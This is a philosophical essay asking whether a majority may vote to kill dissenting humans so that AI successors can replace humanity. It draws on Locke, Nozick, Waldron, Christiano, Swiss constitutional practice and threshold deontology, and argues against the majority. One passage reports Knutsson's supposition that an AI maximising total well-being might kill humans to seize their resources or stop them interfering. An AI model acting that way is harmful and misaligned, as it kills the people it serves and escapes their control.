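An inalienable right, as Feinberg uses the term, is one that its holder cannot give away. An "indefeasible" right is one that others cannot take away without the holder's consent. He argues that the American founders thought the right to life was inalienable but probably not indefeasible, since they accepted that the state could limit natural rights. Anna's dispute with the 80 is about indefeasibility, because they want to take her right away without her consent. Locke's argument lets her infer from the right's inalienability that the majority cannot take it, since a community never acquired a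 power over a right that nobody can give away.

Feinberg also distinguishes a discretionary right, which its holder may choose whether to use, from a mandatory right, which is also a duty. Freedom of movement is discretionary, because a person with a right to go to Boston may stay at home. A child's right to education is mandatory, because the child has to go to school. If the right to life is mandatory, a person must go on living whatever she prefers. If it is discretionary, she may choose to die and may release a doctor from his duty not to kill her.

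Even someone who may choose to die might be unable to give up the right to life itself. A landowner who invites a stranger onto her land waives her right to keep him off, but she still has the right and can tell him to leave. Relinquishing a right, by contrast, is permanent. Feinberg illustrates this with a contract that lets one person kill another whenever he likes and that the other can never cancel. Death is permanent too, but a person who has only waived her right to life can change her mind until she dies.

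Suppose that on the night before plan 1 goes ahead, Ben, one of the 80, decides he wants to live after all. Whether the others may still kill him depends on which view of the right to life is correct.

| View of the right | All 100 freely agree to die | Ben changes his mind | Anna refuses throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke: the holder has a duty to live | Wrong, because nobody had the right to agree | Wrong | Wrong |
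| Feinberg on the American founders: the holder may waive the right but cannot relinquish it | No violation | Killing Ben violates his right | Killing Anna violates her right |
| Nozick: the holder may waive the right or relinquish it | No violation | A violation, unless Ben had bound himself for good | Killing Anna violates her right |

Locke's view resembles the one Feinberg calls paternalist, but Locke thinks people owe their lives to God, while Feinberg's paternalist thinks life always benefits the person who has it. Feinberg finds the view he attributes to the founders "reasonably plausible", and it handles Ben's case well. It seems wrong to hold someone to a decision to die when he no longer wants to, even if he made it freely.

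The last column is the same on every view. The views that allow the 80 to die also limit how they do it. Feinberg notes that a suicide can violate the rights of people who depend on the one who dies, so if the only surgeon among the 100 is one of the 80, the others may have some claim on her. He also imagines a village whose young men may hunt one another to the death for an hour each spring. He doubts that they all take part voluntarily, because a man who stayed at home would be disgraced. If 80 of the 100 are preparing to die for a great cause, some of the 80 may feel the same pressure.

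### What remains of Locke's argument without God

Locke's first step is a claim about God, and readers who reject it need another reason to accept his conclusion. Even believers may find a gap in it, because in section 6 Locke says people have no liberty to destroy themselves, or any creature they own, "but where some nobler use than its bare preservation calls for it". A successionist could call making way for better minds a nobler use. Locke was probably thinking of uses such as killing a cow for food, and he soon adds that people do not exist for one another's uses. Still, if the argument depends on what God wants done with his property, a successionist who believes in God may think God wants successors.

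Anna can rely on a weaker claim than the one Locke tried to prove. If the 80 have authority over her life, they got it either from her or from someone else. She has not given it to them, and nobody else had it to give, unless some people have a natural authority over the lives of others. This argument requires only that Anna hasn't consented to her own death, not that she never could. Unlike Locke's argument, it does not rule out plan 1 when all 100 agree, so a secular follower of Locke reaches roughly the same conclusion as Nozick.

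The reduced argument still assumes that nobody has natural authority over another person's life. Locke defends this by saying that creatures "of the same species and rank" are equals unless God has clearly set one above another. A successionist might agree but claim that the successors would outrank humans as humans outrank cattle. Nozick discusses a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which humans may sacrifice animals for a large enough benefit but may not sacrifice each other. He thinks the position is too minimal, but many people hold something like it, and they have to explain why the successors could not sacrifice humans under the same rule.

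The separateness of people does not explain it, because a cow also has only one life. Nozick's suggested explanation was a person's ability to form an overall plan for her life and live by it. Anna has this ability, and she would not lose it if someone built a machine that was better at it. The appeal to rank is also strange coming from the 80, who are her equals on any account and are proposing to kill her.

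Locke also has a secular argument. In section 131 he says that people leave the state of nature to be safer, and that no rational creature changes his condition in order to be worse off. In section 137 he adds that giving a ruler absolute power over one's life would mean disarming oneself and arming the ruler. This is a good reason not to assume that members of a community have implicitly given it power over their lives. But the argument is weaker than the religious one, because it depends on what people would probably agree to. Someone who cares more about humanity's AI successors than about himself could rationally agree to die for them, and a few successionists seem to be like that.

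Step 5 is also open to doubt, because groups often have powers that no member has alone. A university can award a degree, though no professor can do so alone, and a legislature can cancel a bankrupt's debts. Perhaps authority over life also belongs only to the community as a whole. But people can usually explain what such powers are for and why they should accept the rules that create them. The 80 would have to explain the same things about a power to kill 20 people who threaten nobody, not just point to other collective powers.

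Nozick's secular foundation has critics too. In a review titled "Libertarianism without Foundations", the philosopher Thomas Nagel complained that Nozick's book did not explain why rights should be so strong. Because people are separate, Anna gets nothing in return for her death, but this does not obviously mean that nobody may impose an uncompensated loss on her, since taxes do this every year. Nozick accepted the comparison and condemned most redistributive taxation, which many people will think a reason to doubt his premise. But Anna can accept a side constraint against killing without accepting one against taxes, because someone who loses part of her income can still live as she chooses with the rest, whereas someone who is killed cannot live at all.

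### Whether members of a society have already agreed

The 80 might reply that Anna consented years earlier, by taking part in a society that settles things by vote. They could cite Locke, who writes in section 97 that an agreement to form a community would mean nothing if each member remained free to ignore any decision he disliked. Anna has presumably voted before and expected the losers to comply, so it may look unfair of her to object to the procedure now that she has lost.

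But a person can agree to a procedure for some questions without agreeing to it for all of them. Members of a chess club who let a majority set the subscription have not agreed to let it sell their houses. It is also unclear when Anna agreed to anything. Locke held that only an express promise makes someone a full member of a society. In his view, a person who merely owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads gives "tacit consent" to its laws, and can end the obligation by giving up what he holds there and leaving.

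David Hume objected in 1748 that living in a country no more shows consent to its government than staying on a ship shows consent to the captain's authority, when a man was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. The objection is stronger here than it was against the governments of Hume's day, because a dissatisfied subject could sometimes emigrate. If replacement covers the whole planet, Anna has nowhere to go, so her staying is no evidence of what she accepts.

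Anna may well owe taxes for the benefits she has received, such as schools, roads and protection from crime. But Nozick argues that benefits do not cancel a person's claims. He imagines a couple who will have another child only if they may kill it at the age of three, or at 23. The child would owe them its existence, which is more than Anna owes any government, but they still may not kill it.

A written agreement is harder for Nozick. Suppose all 100 had once signed a charter that allowed the majority to decide anything, including who lives. Locke would call that part of the charter void, since nobody had the right to agree to it. On the view that Feinberg attributes to the founders, Anna could withdraw her consent. But Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he may have to say the charter binds her.

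His own story of "demoktesis" illustrates the difficulty. In it, people sell shares in themselves until everyone owns a share in everyone else, and the shareholders then vote on how each person may live. Essential Scholars (2023), a commentary on the book, concludes that this kind of collective decision-making inevitably violates rights, even though each individual "has a say", because only the majority's decision carries weight. That is true for anyone who never sold shares in themselves. But if people may sell all the rights over themselves, it is hard to see what complaint someone who did so freely and knowingly could have.

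Nozick could reply that a clause about deciding "anything" is too vague to include death, or that people rarely sign such charters freely. Those replies would cover most real charters but not a clear and voluntary one, where Locke's or Feinberg's view would protect a dissenter better. Her children would be safe on any of these views. Locke insists in section 116 that a father's agreements cannot bind his son, who decides for himself when he grows up. Even Thomas Hobbes, who gave rulers far more power than Locke did, thought that nobody could give up by agreement the liberty to defend his own life. As Feinberg explains, however, that liberty is worth much less than a claim-right. Anna does no wrong by resisting, but the 80 are still free to kill her if they can.

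### Soldiers ordered to their deaths

Many states conscript soldiers, some of whom die. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, part of a course taught by the philosopher Michael Sandel, presents this as a puzzle about Locke, who says the government may not violate the right to life but may require citizens to sacrifice their lives in war. If a majority may send a citizen to the front, it appears to have some power over that citizen's life. Rousseau thought it did, and held that a citizen must die when the state needs it.

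In section 139, Locke says that a sergeant may order a soldier "to march up to the mouth of a cannon" and a general may hang him for deserting, but neither may take a penny of the soldier's money. He explains that commanders have their power in order to preserve the army and the commonwealth, and the soldier's money has nothing to do with that purpose. Their power is not arbitrary, even though it is absolute within those limits.

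Conscription is not arbitrary partly because a general law applies to everyone and does not let an official pick out victims at whim. But Locke also requires that laws aim at preservation. In section 135 he says that the legislature's power "hath no other end but preservation". Plan 1 treats everyone alike but preserves no one, so its generality is not enough to support the 80.

Plan 1 also requires Anna to die, while the general's plan could succeed even if every soldier in the breach survived. The general may sincerely hope that the soldiers he sends into terrible danger live, but the 80 cannot hope this about Anna.

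Conscription does not fit easily into Locke's argument. He holds that nobody can transfer a power he lacks, so he has to explain how a general acquired the right to order a man to near-certain death. Locke could answer that people have a natural power to do what they think will preserve themselves and others, even at great risk, and that they give this power up to the community when they join it. A person may choose to risk his life defending his neighbours. But in section 6 Locke says that the duty to preserve others applies when a person's own preservation "comes not in competition", and it does compete when he is ordered to face cannon fire. Locke can therefore explain a volunteer's position better than an unwilling conscript's.

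Someone who takes Nozick's side constraints seriously can avoid the difficulty by condemning conscription, because forcing one person into the line of fire to protect others seems to use him for their benefit. This position is consistent, but it would rule out conscription even against an invader who meant to kill everyone in the country, and many people who believe in a right to life would not accept that. They can allow a draft in such a war and still reject plan 1, because the draft would be a way to keep people alive.

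## The democratic objection: who decides what the right requires

Locke struggled to explain how a general could acquire a right over a soldier's life that the soldier never had. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought people who raised this difficulty had put the question badly. In the chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762) titled "The Right of Life and Death", he argues that a man may risk his life to save it. Nobody calls a man a suicide if he jumps out of a window to escape a fire and the fall kills him. Rousseau holds that people form a political community to stay alive, and that whoever wants that end must accept the means, which include risks and even some deaths. A citizen who has lived in safety at other people's expense must be ready to give up his life for them, and he no longer judges when. If the government tells him that the state needs his death, he must accept, because his life has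 become a conditional gift from the state.

The 80 could also cite Rousseau's account of voting later in the same book. He argues that a vote reveals the general will, which is what citizens want when they consider the common good, and that a citizen on the losing side was mistaken about it. Anna would then be wrong about what she wants as a citizen, and the 80 would be carrying out her real will by killing her.

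Rousseau claimed more for the community against its members than almost any other writer, but even his theory does not support the 80. The purpose of his social contract is to preserve the people who make it. He adds that the state may not put to death, even as an example to others, anyone "whom it can leave alive without danger", and Anna endangers nobody. He also thinks that a vote reveals the general will only while the majority still aims at the common good. If the 80 sincerely believed that the rest would die unless Anna did, Rousseau might tell her to accept their judgment. That is alarming, but it would not justify plan 1, because Anna was supposed to obey for the sake of preserving people, and plan 1 preserves nobody.

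### Waldron's case for letting the majority decide

A modern democrat can drop the idea that Anna's life is a gift from the state and argue instead that people disagree about what the right to life requires, somebody has to settle the disagreement, and a vote may be the fairest way to do it. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) develops this argument against letting courts strike down a law, or refuse to apply it, because they think it violates rights.

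Waldron argues that a rule letting a legislature's decisions stand unless they violate rights settles nothing, because people disagree about which laws violate rights. They need a procedure that both sides can accept as legitimate even though one of them will lose.

Waldron compares legislatures with courts in two respects, the first of which is how likely each is to reach the right answer. Judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of a bill of rights, whereas the British House of Commons directly discussed the moral status of the fetus and the situation of pregnant women when it debated abortion in 1966. In the same decade, Parliament also abolished the death penalty for murder and legalised homosexual acts between consenting men, so elected majorities sometimes do protect unpopular people. Waldron concludes that courts are not clearly more likely to reach the right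 answer.

The objection also concerns fairness. A citizen who loses can ask why these people decided the matter and why the votes on her side did not count for more. Legislators can answer that she had the same say as everyone else in electing them, and that majority voting gives each opinion the greatest weight it can have while all opinions count equally. Nine judges have no comparable answer because, although they also settle their disagreements by majority vote, often five to four, they do not represent anybody.

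The 80 could likewise ask Anna's lawyers why 18 experts on a UN committee, or the judges who struck down Germany's Aviation Security Act, should decide what counts as an arbitrary killing. The 80 have thought about the right to life, heard Anna's arguments and given her a vote. Although they may be mistaken, the experts may be too.

The 80 can make this argument without saying that a majority creates rights or that there is no truth about them. Waldron accepts that there may be a truth about rights, and that democratic bodies will sometimes violate them. His majority therefore has authority to decide which view of Anna's moral claim the community acts on, but no power, in Hohfeld's sense, to abolish the claim. This distinction gives Anna little practical protection, because she still dies if the community acts on the wrong view.

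### Whether a vote to kill dissenters meets Waldron's conditions

Waldron makes four assumptions about the society he has in mind, and says that his argument fails where they do not hold.

1. *Its democratic institutions work reasonably well.* The 100 satisfy most of this, since everyone has an equal vote and nobody cheats. Waldron imagines a legislature with committees and several rounds of debate, but the 80 could set one up.
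2. *It has independent courts in reasonably good order.* The example does not mention courts, but nothing prevents the 100 from having them.
3. *Most of its members are committed to individual and minority rights.* They accept that people have interests and liberties that others may not override merely because most people would find it convenient.
4. *Its members disagree about rights persistently, substantially and in good faith.* They all believe in rights but differ over what follows from them.

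The vote on plan 1 may not meet two of Waldron's assumptions, that people are committed to rights and that they disagree about rights in good faith. Suppose the 80 think that rights are an obstacle to a better future. Waldron knows that some people reject rights on utilitarian grounds, but he assumes that they are few. Here they would be four-fifths of the population, so his argument would not apply.

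Suppose instead that the 80 say they believe in the right to life and think it permits this killing. Waldron insists that sincere people often disagree about the central cases of a right, so the question isn't beyond dispute just because killing a healthy adult against her will is the central case of what this right forbids. But people who disagree about hate speech each have a view of free speech on which the state may not silence whomever it likes. The 80 need a comparable view of the right to life, one that rules out some killings. If their view lets them kill 20 peaceful people for the sake of happier beings, it is hard to name a killing it would forbid when the killers expected enough good to follow.

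Waldron's account of majority tyranny weakens the 80's position. He argues that tyranny of the majority occurs when the decision is wrong and the losing voters are also the people whose rights it violates; losing a vote is not enough. He thinks this rarely happens in disputes such as the one over abortion, where many women and many men vote on each side. Plan 1 puts everyone's life at stake, but if people may waive the right to life, the 80 who agree to die have no complaint. The people killed against their will are then exactly those who voted no, which is the overlap Waldron treats as a warning sign.

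In a footnote, Waldron also concedes that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat may not vote on which of them goes overboard. They may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest. The 80 could call plan 1 a general rule because it kills everyone. But the passengers need a rule because somebody has to leave the boat, whereas none of the 100 has to die.

Even though Waldron's conditions fail, judges might not save Anna. He warns that courts cannot help a minority whose rights have no support in the society, because the judges may share the majority's attitudes. If 80 of 100 adults want replacement, eight of a court's ten judges might well want it too.

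### Why a majority's authority might run out

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, called rights "political trumps held by individuals" in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A person has a right, in this sense, when a collective goal is not enough to justify imposing some loss on her. Dworkin allowed that a government might override a right to prevent a catastrophe, but not merely because most people would prefer a policy.

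In another argument about which preferences should count, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for things one would have or enjoy oneself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have. He thought that if a decision gives weight to people's wishes about others' lives as well as their own, it counts some people twice. The 80 will not be alive to enjoy the successors' world, so their support for plan 1 is almost entirely external. But so is the support for many admirable policies, such as sending famine relief abroad. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting an external preference once is not counting it twice. A dissenter should not rest her case on Dworkin's argument, because the trouble with the 80 is that they would kill her, and a selfish majority that would kill her for her land would be no better.

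Dworkin's later argument, as Waldron reports it, is about when anyone should accept a majority decision. If terrorists gave their hostage a vote on whether to kill him, the vote would have no legitimacy, because they do not regard him with equal concern and respect. Waldron replies that Dworkin cannot require voters to hold the correct view of one another's rights, since no political system would meet that standard. He can require only that they take those rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are. The 80 might claim to have done this, and Anna would then need a limit that does not depend on their sincerity.

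Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starts from the principle that a just society advances its members' interests equally. People disagree about what this takes, so their society must at least treat them as equals in ways that each of them can see, a requirement he calls public equality. A society can do this by giving people an equal say in common decisions and liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and association. People also need a minimum of economic resources. A majority has authority because voting puts public equality into practice. When it knowingly passes a law that violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, it undermines the source of its own authority, and nobody has a duty to obey that law.

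On this account, the vote has no value in such a case, so there is nothing for the violation to outweigh. Christiano compares it to a sadist's pleasure, which one might think is worth nothing even though pleasure is normally good in itself. He also imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some weight, the wishes of millions would presumably outweigh a couple of lost ballots, yet a court could plainly strike down the law. Christiano's list of liberal rights does not mention the right to life, but killing Anna would deprive her of every future ballot, along with her freedom of conscience and association, so a theory that protects those rights can hardly allow the majority to kill her.

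One might object that plan 1 does not violate equality, because it kills everybody. Christiano's theory helps to answer this. As Ten (2011) describes it in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, a commentary on Christiano's book, public equality requires people to compare one person's interests with another's, never with the sum of many people's interests. Anna's interest in staying alive is greater than any one supporter's interest in seeing humanity replaced, and it makes no difference that there are 80 supporters.

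Christiano's theory is about how people who already share a society should decide things together. A successionist will want to compare Anna with a future successor instead. If beings who do not yet exist can have claims, one successor's long and happy life might seem to matter more than what remains of hers. A successionist who argues this way is relying on the interests of possible beings, and no longer on the authority of the vote.

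Ten doubts that Christiano can separate the fairness of a procedure so sharply from the justice of its results. Christiano says that democratic authority also weakens when a group never gets its way, and he requires every group's interests to be satisfied above some threshold. Ten asks why the same should not hold for badly treated migrants or for criminals who receive excessive sentences. If Ten is right, the limits on majorities are wider than Christiano thinks, which does not help the 80. Anna would still have to pay her taxes and obey other laws, since by Ten's account a majority loses authority only over the particular law that violates public equality.

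Christiano argues that robust democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do, and that a minority at risk from a majority is unlikely to be safer under an even smaller group. He does not conclude that somebody other than the voters should rule. Anna therefore has a reason to defend voting on most questions, particularly if the alternative is a few companies deciding humanity's future.

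### Disagreeing about the right and setting it aside

Legislatures often vote on what the right to life covers. They decide when abortion is lawful, when police officers may shoot, and whether doctors may help a dying patient end her life. They even vote on what counts as death. Japan's transplant law of 1997 treated a person whose brain had irreversibly stopped working as dead only if she had agreed in writing to donate her organs, and parliament relaxed that requirement in 2009. People who think such a patient is still alive may believe the law permits killing. They and the law's supporters disagree about whether she is alive, but both accept that surgeons may not kill a living person for her organs.

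A law that let surgeons take a healthy person's organs against her will whenever five patients needed them would be different. Nobody would doubt that the donor was alive or that the operation killed her. The majority would have decided to sacrifice her life to meet other people's needs, and it would be overriding her right to life even if it called the law an interpretation of that right.

Plan 1 is like the organ law. We can test whether the 80 are sincere by asking what they would say if they were the minority. Suppose 80 other people wanted humanity to die out so that wild animals could have the planet, and the successionists were among the 20 who objected. If the successionists would deny that a vote could take their lives, they do not believe the reading of the right that they offer Anna. A consistent fanatic could pass this test by agreeing to be killed, so passing it does not prove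 that a reading is correct.

Some other replacement plans raise questions about what the right covers. People who agree that nobody may kill Anna can still disagree about whether scanning her brain kills her, or how much danger a government may expose her to, and a vote has a better claim to settle such questions. The vote need not settle them in the same way for everyone. In 1991, New Jersey adopted a legal definition of death that lets doctors declare a patient dead on the basis of brain tests, except when this would violate the patient's religious beliefs.

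Waldron could reply that somebody must still decide whether a law interprets the right or sets it aside, and that people will disagree about this too. That is true, and whoever decides may get it wrong. But Waldron says that a society needs to settle a disagreement only when it must act together, so it does not need an official view on the meaning of *Hamlet*. Taxes and traffic laws require a common rule, but the 80 could choose to end their own lives and leave the 20 alone. They would not get the complete replacement they want, but wanting everyone to take part does not make a common decision necessary.

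### The Swiss limit on popular initiatives

Switzerland gives its voters unusually large powers but still keeps some questions off the ballot. If 100,000 citizens sign a popular initiative, the country votes on their proposed constitutional amendment, which passes if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it. But under article 139 of the constitution, parliament must declare an initiative wholly or partly invalid if it violates mandatory international law.

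The constitution does not define this term. The Swiss government takes it to include the bans on torture, slavery, genocide and wars of aggression, the core of the law of war, and the rule against sending refugees back to persecution. It also includes the guarantees in the European Convention on Human Rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency, among them the ban on arbitrary killing. An initiative to carry out plan 1 should therefore never reach the voters.

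Parliament has rarely used the rule. In 1996 it rejected an asylum initiative that would have expelled people who entered illegally, without checking whether they faced persecution at home. The rule was unwritten until the constitution of 1999. In 2015 parliament removed a sentence from an initiative on deporting foreign criminals because it defined mandatory international law too narrowly. Voters rejected the rest the following year. But parliament let the country vote in 2009 on a ban on new minarets, although critics thought it violated religious freedom. The ban passed with 57.5 per cent.

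The closest the Swiss have recently come to a vote on killing was in 2010, when relatives of a murder victim launched an initiative to bring back the death penalty for murders involving sexual abuse. They withdrew it a day after its official publication, before parliament had to decide whether it was valid.

This arrangement should trouble Waldron less than a constitutional court does, because an elected parliament applies it. But this also makes it weak, because if four-fifths of the Swiss wanted replacement, they could elect members who would interpret the exception so that it had no effect.

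### The Swiss climate judgment and its aftermath

Switzerland also faced a dispute over whether judges abroad may overrule a democracy. The KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older women, argued that weak climate policy endangered them because heatwaves are especially dangerous for women their age. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights let the association bring the claim but held that the individual women did not meet the strict test for being victims. The court found violations of the right to private and family life, by 16 votes to one, and of the right of access to a court, unanimously, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024). The women had also relied on the right to life, but the court did not decide that part of the claim.

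The judges expected the democratic objection. *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, by Eckes, quotes them as saying that democracy "cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law. Jessica Simor, a lawyer for the women, went further and described democracy as including universal rights "which matter irrespective of what the majority decides". Persuasion quotes her remark in an essay critical of the ruling.

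Critics of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment pointed out that Swiss voters had rejected a law to cut carbon emissions in a 2021 referendum. The newspaper Tages-Anzeiger warned that democracy would come under pressure if courts began to shape policy, according to Swissinfo's *‘Absurd’ European climate ruling could harm democracy, say Swiss press*. Even Eckes, who defends the judgment in *“It’s the democracy, stupid!” in defence of KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025), concedes an apparent tension with majority rule when a few litigants ask a few unelected judges to limit it. She replies that the court left much to national politics. It required states to quantify a fair national carbon budget but did not write their climate laws.

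In June 2024, both houses of the Swiss parliament condemned the judgment as judicial activism and declared that Switzerland was already doing enough to comply. The government largely agreed in August. The Committee of Ministers, in which European governments supervise how states carry out the court's judgments, was not satisfied. In March 2025 it sent the Swiss government "back to the drawing board", as the KlimaSeniorinnen put it, and that September they still called the implementation insufficient.

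Waldron's argument is stronger against this judgment than against a ruling that stopped plan 1. How fast a country should cut its emissions depends on costs, forecasts and other countries' efforts, and people who care about the lives of older women can reasonably disagree about it. A court that forbade the 80 to kill Anna would not have to choose among policies, because they could comply by doing nothing to her. But the aftermath of the climate judgment suggests that such a ruling might achieve little against a determined majority. Governments can spend years arguing with a parliament about a carbon budget, but plan 1 might be carried out before their committee's next meeting.

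## The view that rights yield when enough is at stake

A successionist who cannot rely on the vote can still appeal to the successors' interests. There might be billions of them, each with a longer and happier life than Anna's. That much good might seem to outweigh 20 deaths, whatever the result of the vote.

### The utilitarian case for killing and replacing everyone

Traditional utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a greater total of well-being, counting happiness as positive and suffering as negative. Suppose the world has room for only 100 beings, and each of the 100 adults has 40 units of well-being still to come, for a total of 4,000. If the majority of 80 could painlessly kill everyone and put 100 machines in their place, each with 41 units to come, the total would be 4,100. On this view, killing everyone would be right unless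 some other option produced an even higher total.

Knutsson (2017) calls this kind of case "Suboptimal Earth" in a paper that *Inquiry* published in 2019 as *The World Destruction Argument*. Someone can kill all humans and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, and the future will contain slightly more well-being as a result. The philosopher Dale Jamieson had described a similar problem in 1984. In another of Knutsson's cases, people have already built a paradise without suffering, and utilitarianism still implies that it would be right to kill them all for the sake of a slightly better one.

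Knutsson does not recommend any of this. He is defending negative utilitarianism, the view that the only aim should be to minimise suffering. Its critics object that it would require painlessly killing everyone, and he replies that traditional utilitarianism faces an objection at least as serious. He is not a neutral judge of the two theories, since he doubts that positive well-being exists. But his point about replacement follows from the definition of a right act, so it does not depend on that doubt.

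Some utilitarians might accept the conclusion and try to make it less shocking. In a 2016 newspaper article, the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö asked why "we" should not step down in favour of beings who are wiser, more peaceful and better at enjoying life. He expects these beings to be genetically improved people at first and artificial intelligences later, and he imagines a night sky in which every light is a "blissful robot". Knutsson, who translated the passage, notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind. But Anna will not step down, so a utilitarian who still wants her replaced has to defend killing her.

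Others reply that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. Knutsson agrees that utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with people who want other things. Anyone who used AI to kill humanity would also risk losing the good future they hoped for, or filling it with suffering. But he thinks that somebody might be confident enough in an AI's values to take that risk, and that an AI pursuing the greatest total might kill humans to use their resources or to stop them from interfering. If this reply is Anna's only protection, she is safe only while killing her seems unlikely to have the best results.

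The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that people usually get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating, so a good utilitarian would train herself not to kill innocent people. Knutsson answers that this does not change which acts are right, and that if killing everyone had the best results, it would still be right, even for someone whose good character prevented it. It could also be best for a president or the head of a company to be ready to break the rule against killing when vast amounts of well-being are at stake, and calculating seems most appropriate for a choice about the whole future.

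### Rights that hold up to a threshold

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The absolutists among them hold that these acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Absolutism would protect Anna completely, but it would also forbid some acts that prevent catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. Many people would reject any theory that forbids the torture even then. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold in the face of such "catastrophic moral horror".

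The American legal philosopher Michael Moore took this view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission that had largely defended the interrogation methods of the country's security service. Moore held that killing or torturing an innocent person is wrong even if it would save two or three others, but becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough of them. Philosophers call this position threshold deontology. He rejected the claim that one should let a terrorist's bomb destroy a city rather than torture one innocent person.

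A right can still matter even when the threshold for overriding it is passed. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik discovers a bomb that will kill 10,001 people unless he removes its detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Johnson supposes that both are morally required to act. Claudia may be proud and excited, but if Janik felt the same way, people would worry about his character. He ought to feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze called "tragic-remorse", because he has compromised the bystander's dignity even though he did the right thing.

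The pride that Sutton recommends might be appropriate if everybody gave way to AI willingly, but it would not be if somebody had to kill Anna. And if the 80 carried out plan 1, nobody would be left to feel remorse for killing her.

### Why 10,000 lives and not 9,000?

Larry Alexander criticised Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). The main objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If saving 1,000 people can justify torturing an innocent person, why not set the threshold at 900 or 2,000 instead? Alexander and Moore treat this as the theory's main difficulty in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry they later wrote together.

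Alexander also found a stranger problem just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 lives and a bomb threatens 9,999 people. Nobody may kill the bystander to stop it. But someone could push one more person into the danger zone, and would then be permitted to kill the bystander to save all 10,000. It is hard to believe that the bystander's right to life could depend on whether someone does this. If future successors count towards the threshold, the 80 could pass it even more easily, just by planning to build more successors.

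In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replied to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary. He argued that the more stringent obligation takes priority on both sides of it. The duty not to kill an innocent person might be more stringent than the duty to save three people but less stringent than the duty to save a city. The threshold is then the point where the duty to save becomes the more stringent one, so Moore does not have to add it to the theory from outside. But he still needs a way to measure stringency. If he measured it only by how much good an act does, his theory would become a kind of consequentialism, in which a right is just one weighty consideration among others.

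A vague threshold can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly when evening becomes night, but midnight is certainly night. A legal system may need an exact figure, as it does for the voting age, and a vote might be a fair way to choose between 9,000 and 10,000 lives. But even if the 80 could set that number because they are the majority, their vote would not settle whether a successor that has not been built counts as one of the lives at stake.

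### One killing to save 10,000 lives

Suppose the 100 adults have already agreed that nobody may kill innocent people unless doing so saves at least 10,000 lives for each person killed. Plan 1 kills 20 people against their will. If the other 80 can waive their own right to life, the plan has to save at least 200,000 lives to be permissible. If Locke was right that they cannot, all 100 deaths count, and the plan has to save at least a million.

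Plan 1 saves no one, so the 80 can meet the threshold only if creating a life counts at least partly as saving one. The table shows how many successors they would need, assuming the 80 can waive their own right to life.

| How much creating one life counts | Successors needed to justify killing the 20 |
|---|---|
| As much as saving one life | 200,000 |
| A hundredth as much | 20 million |
| A millionth as much | 200 billion |
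| Nothing | No number is enough |

A traditional utilitarian would choose the first row, because a happy year adds the same amount to the total whoever lives it. Most people would not choose it. A hospital that let 10 patients die could not make up for it by opening a fertility clinic that led to 11 births. The patients lost their lives, but no unborn child would have lost anything if the clinic had never opened.

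Many people who agree about the hospital still think it would be good for happy people to live in the future, so they might choose one of the middle rows. But that choice would not protect Anna for long. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every century of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies prevents about 10³⁸ possible human lives, a 1 followed by 38 zeros. With that many lives at stake, the 80 would pass the threshold even if creating a life counted for a trillionth as much as saving one.

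However, the 80 may count only the successors who would exist because the 20 had died. If the 80 can build nearly all the successors and still leave the 20 alone, killing Anna gains them only the land and energy she uses. If a successor needs a thousandth of what she does, her death would make room for 1,000, which is far too few even if creating a life counted as much as saving one. But if engineers cut a successor's needs to a tenth of that, her death would make room for 10,000 and meet the threshold. Anna's right to life should not depend on how efficient computers become, so she needs a reason to choose the last row.

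### Averting disaster and adding happiness

Moore's and Johnson's examples offer such a reason, because in all of them people will die unless somebody acts. Alexander describes Moore as thinking that good consequences are especially likely to justify a wrong if they avert something horrible, as opposed to "merely making people quite well off". This leaves open that a large enough gain might also justify a wrong. But few people would allow one person to be killed to make a billion comfortable people noticeably happier for the rest of their lives, even though the total gain would be enormous. Since the billion people already exist, the objection cannot be only that the beneficiaries don't exist.

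Some people who do not exist yet surely count. Suppose buried nuclear waste will poison a million people born 200 years from now unless someone kills a bystander. Anyone who would let Janik kill to save 10,001 living people could hardly ignore these million, who will live and suffer if nobody acts. The successors are in a different position, because if the 80 give up on replacement, the successors will never exist to suffer from that decision.

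Some philosophers, including Ingmar Persson, think that never existing can be worse for a merely possible person than having a good life. In *Persson's merely possible persons*, Bykvist and Campbell (2020) object that his argument is invalid and has false premises. If Persson were right, Anna would find it harder to insist on the last row.

Johnson's explanation of the threshold supports Anna. Johnson argues that respect for persons itself requires people to acknowledge everyone whom their actions or inactions will affect for the worse. On her account, consequences do not simply outweigh that respect once they are large enough. The 10,001 people near the bomb matter to Janik's decision because he would be leaving them to die, whereas the 80 would not be leaving any successor to die by letting Anna live.

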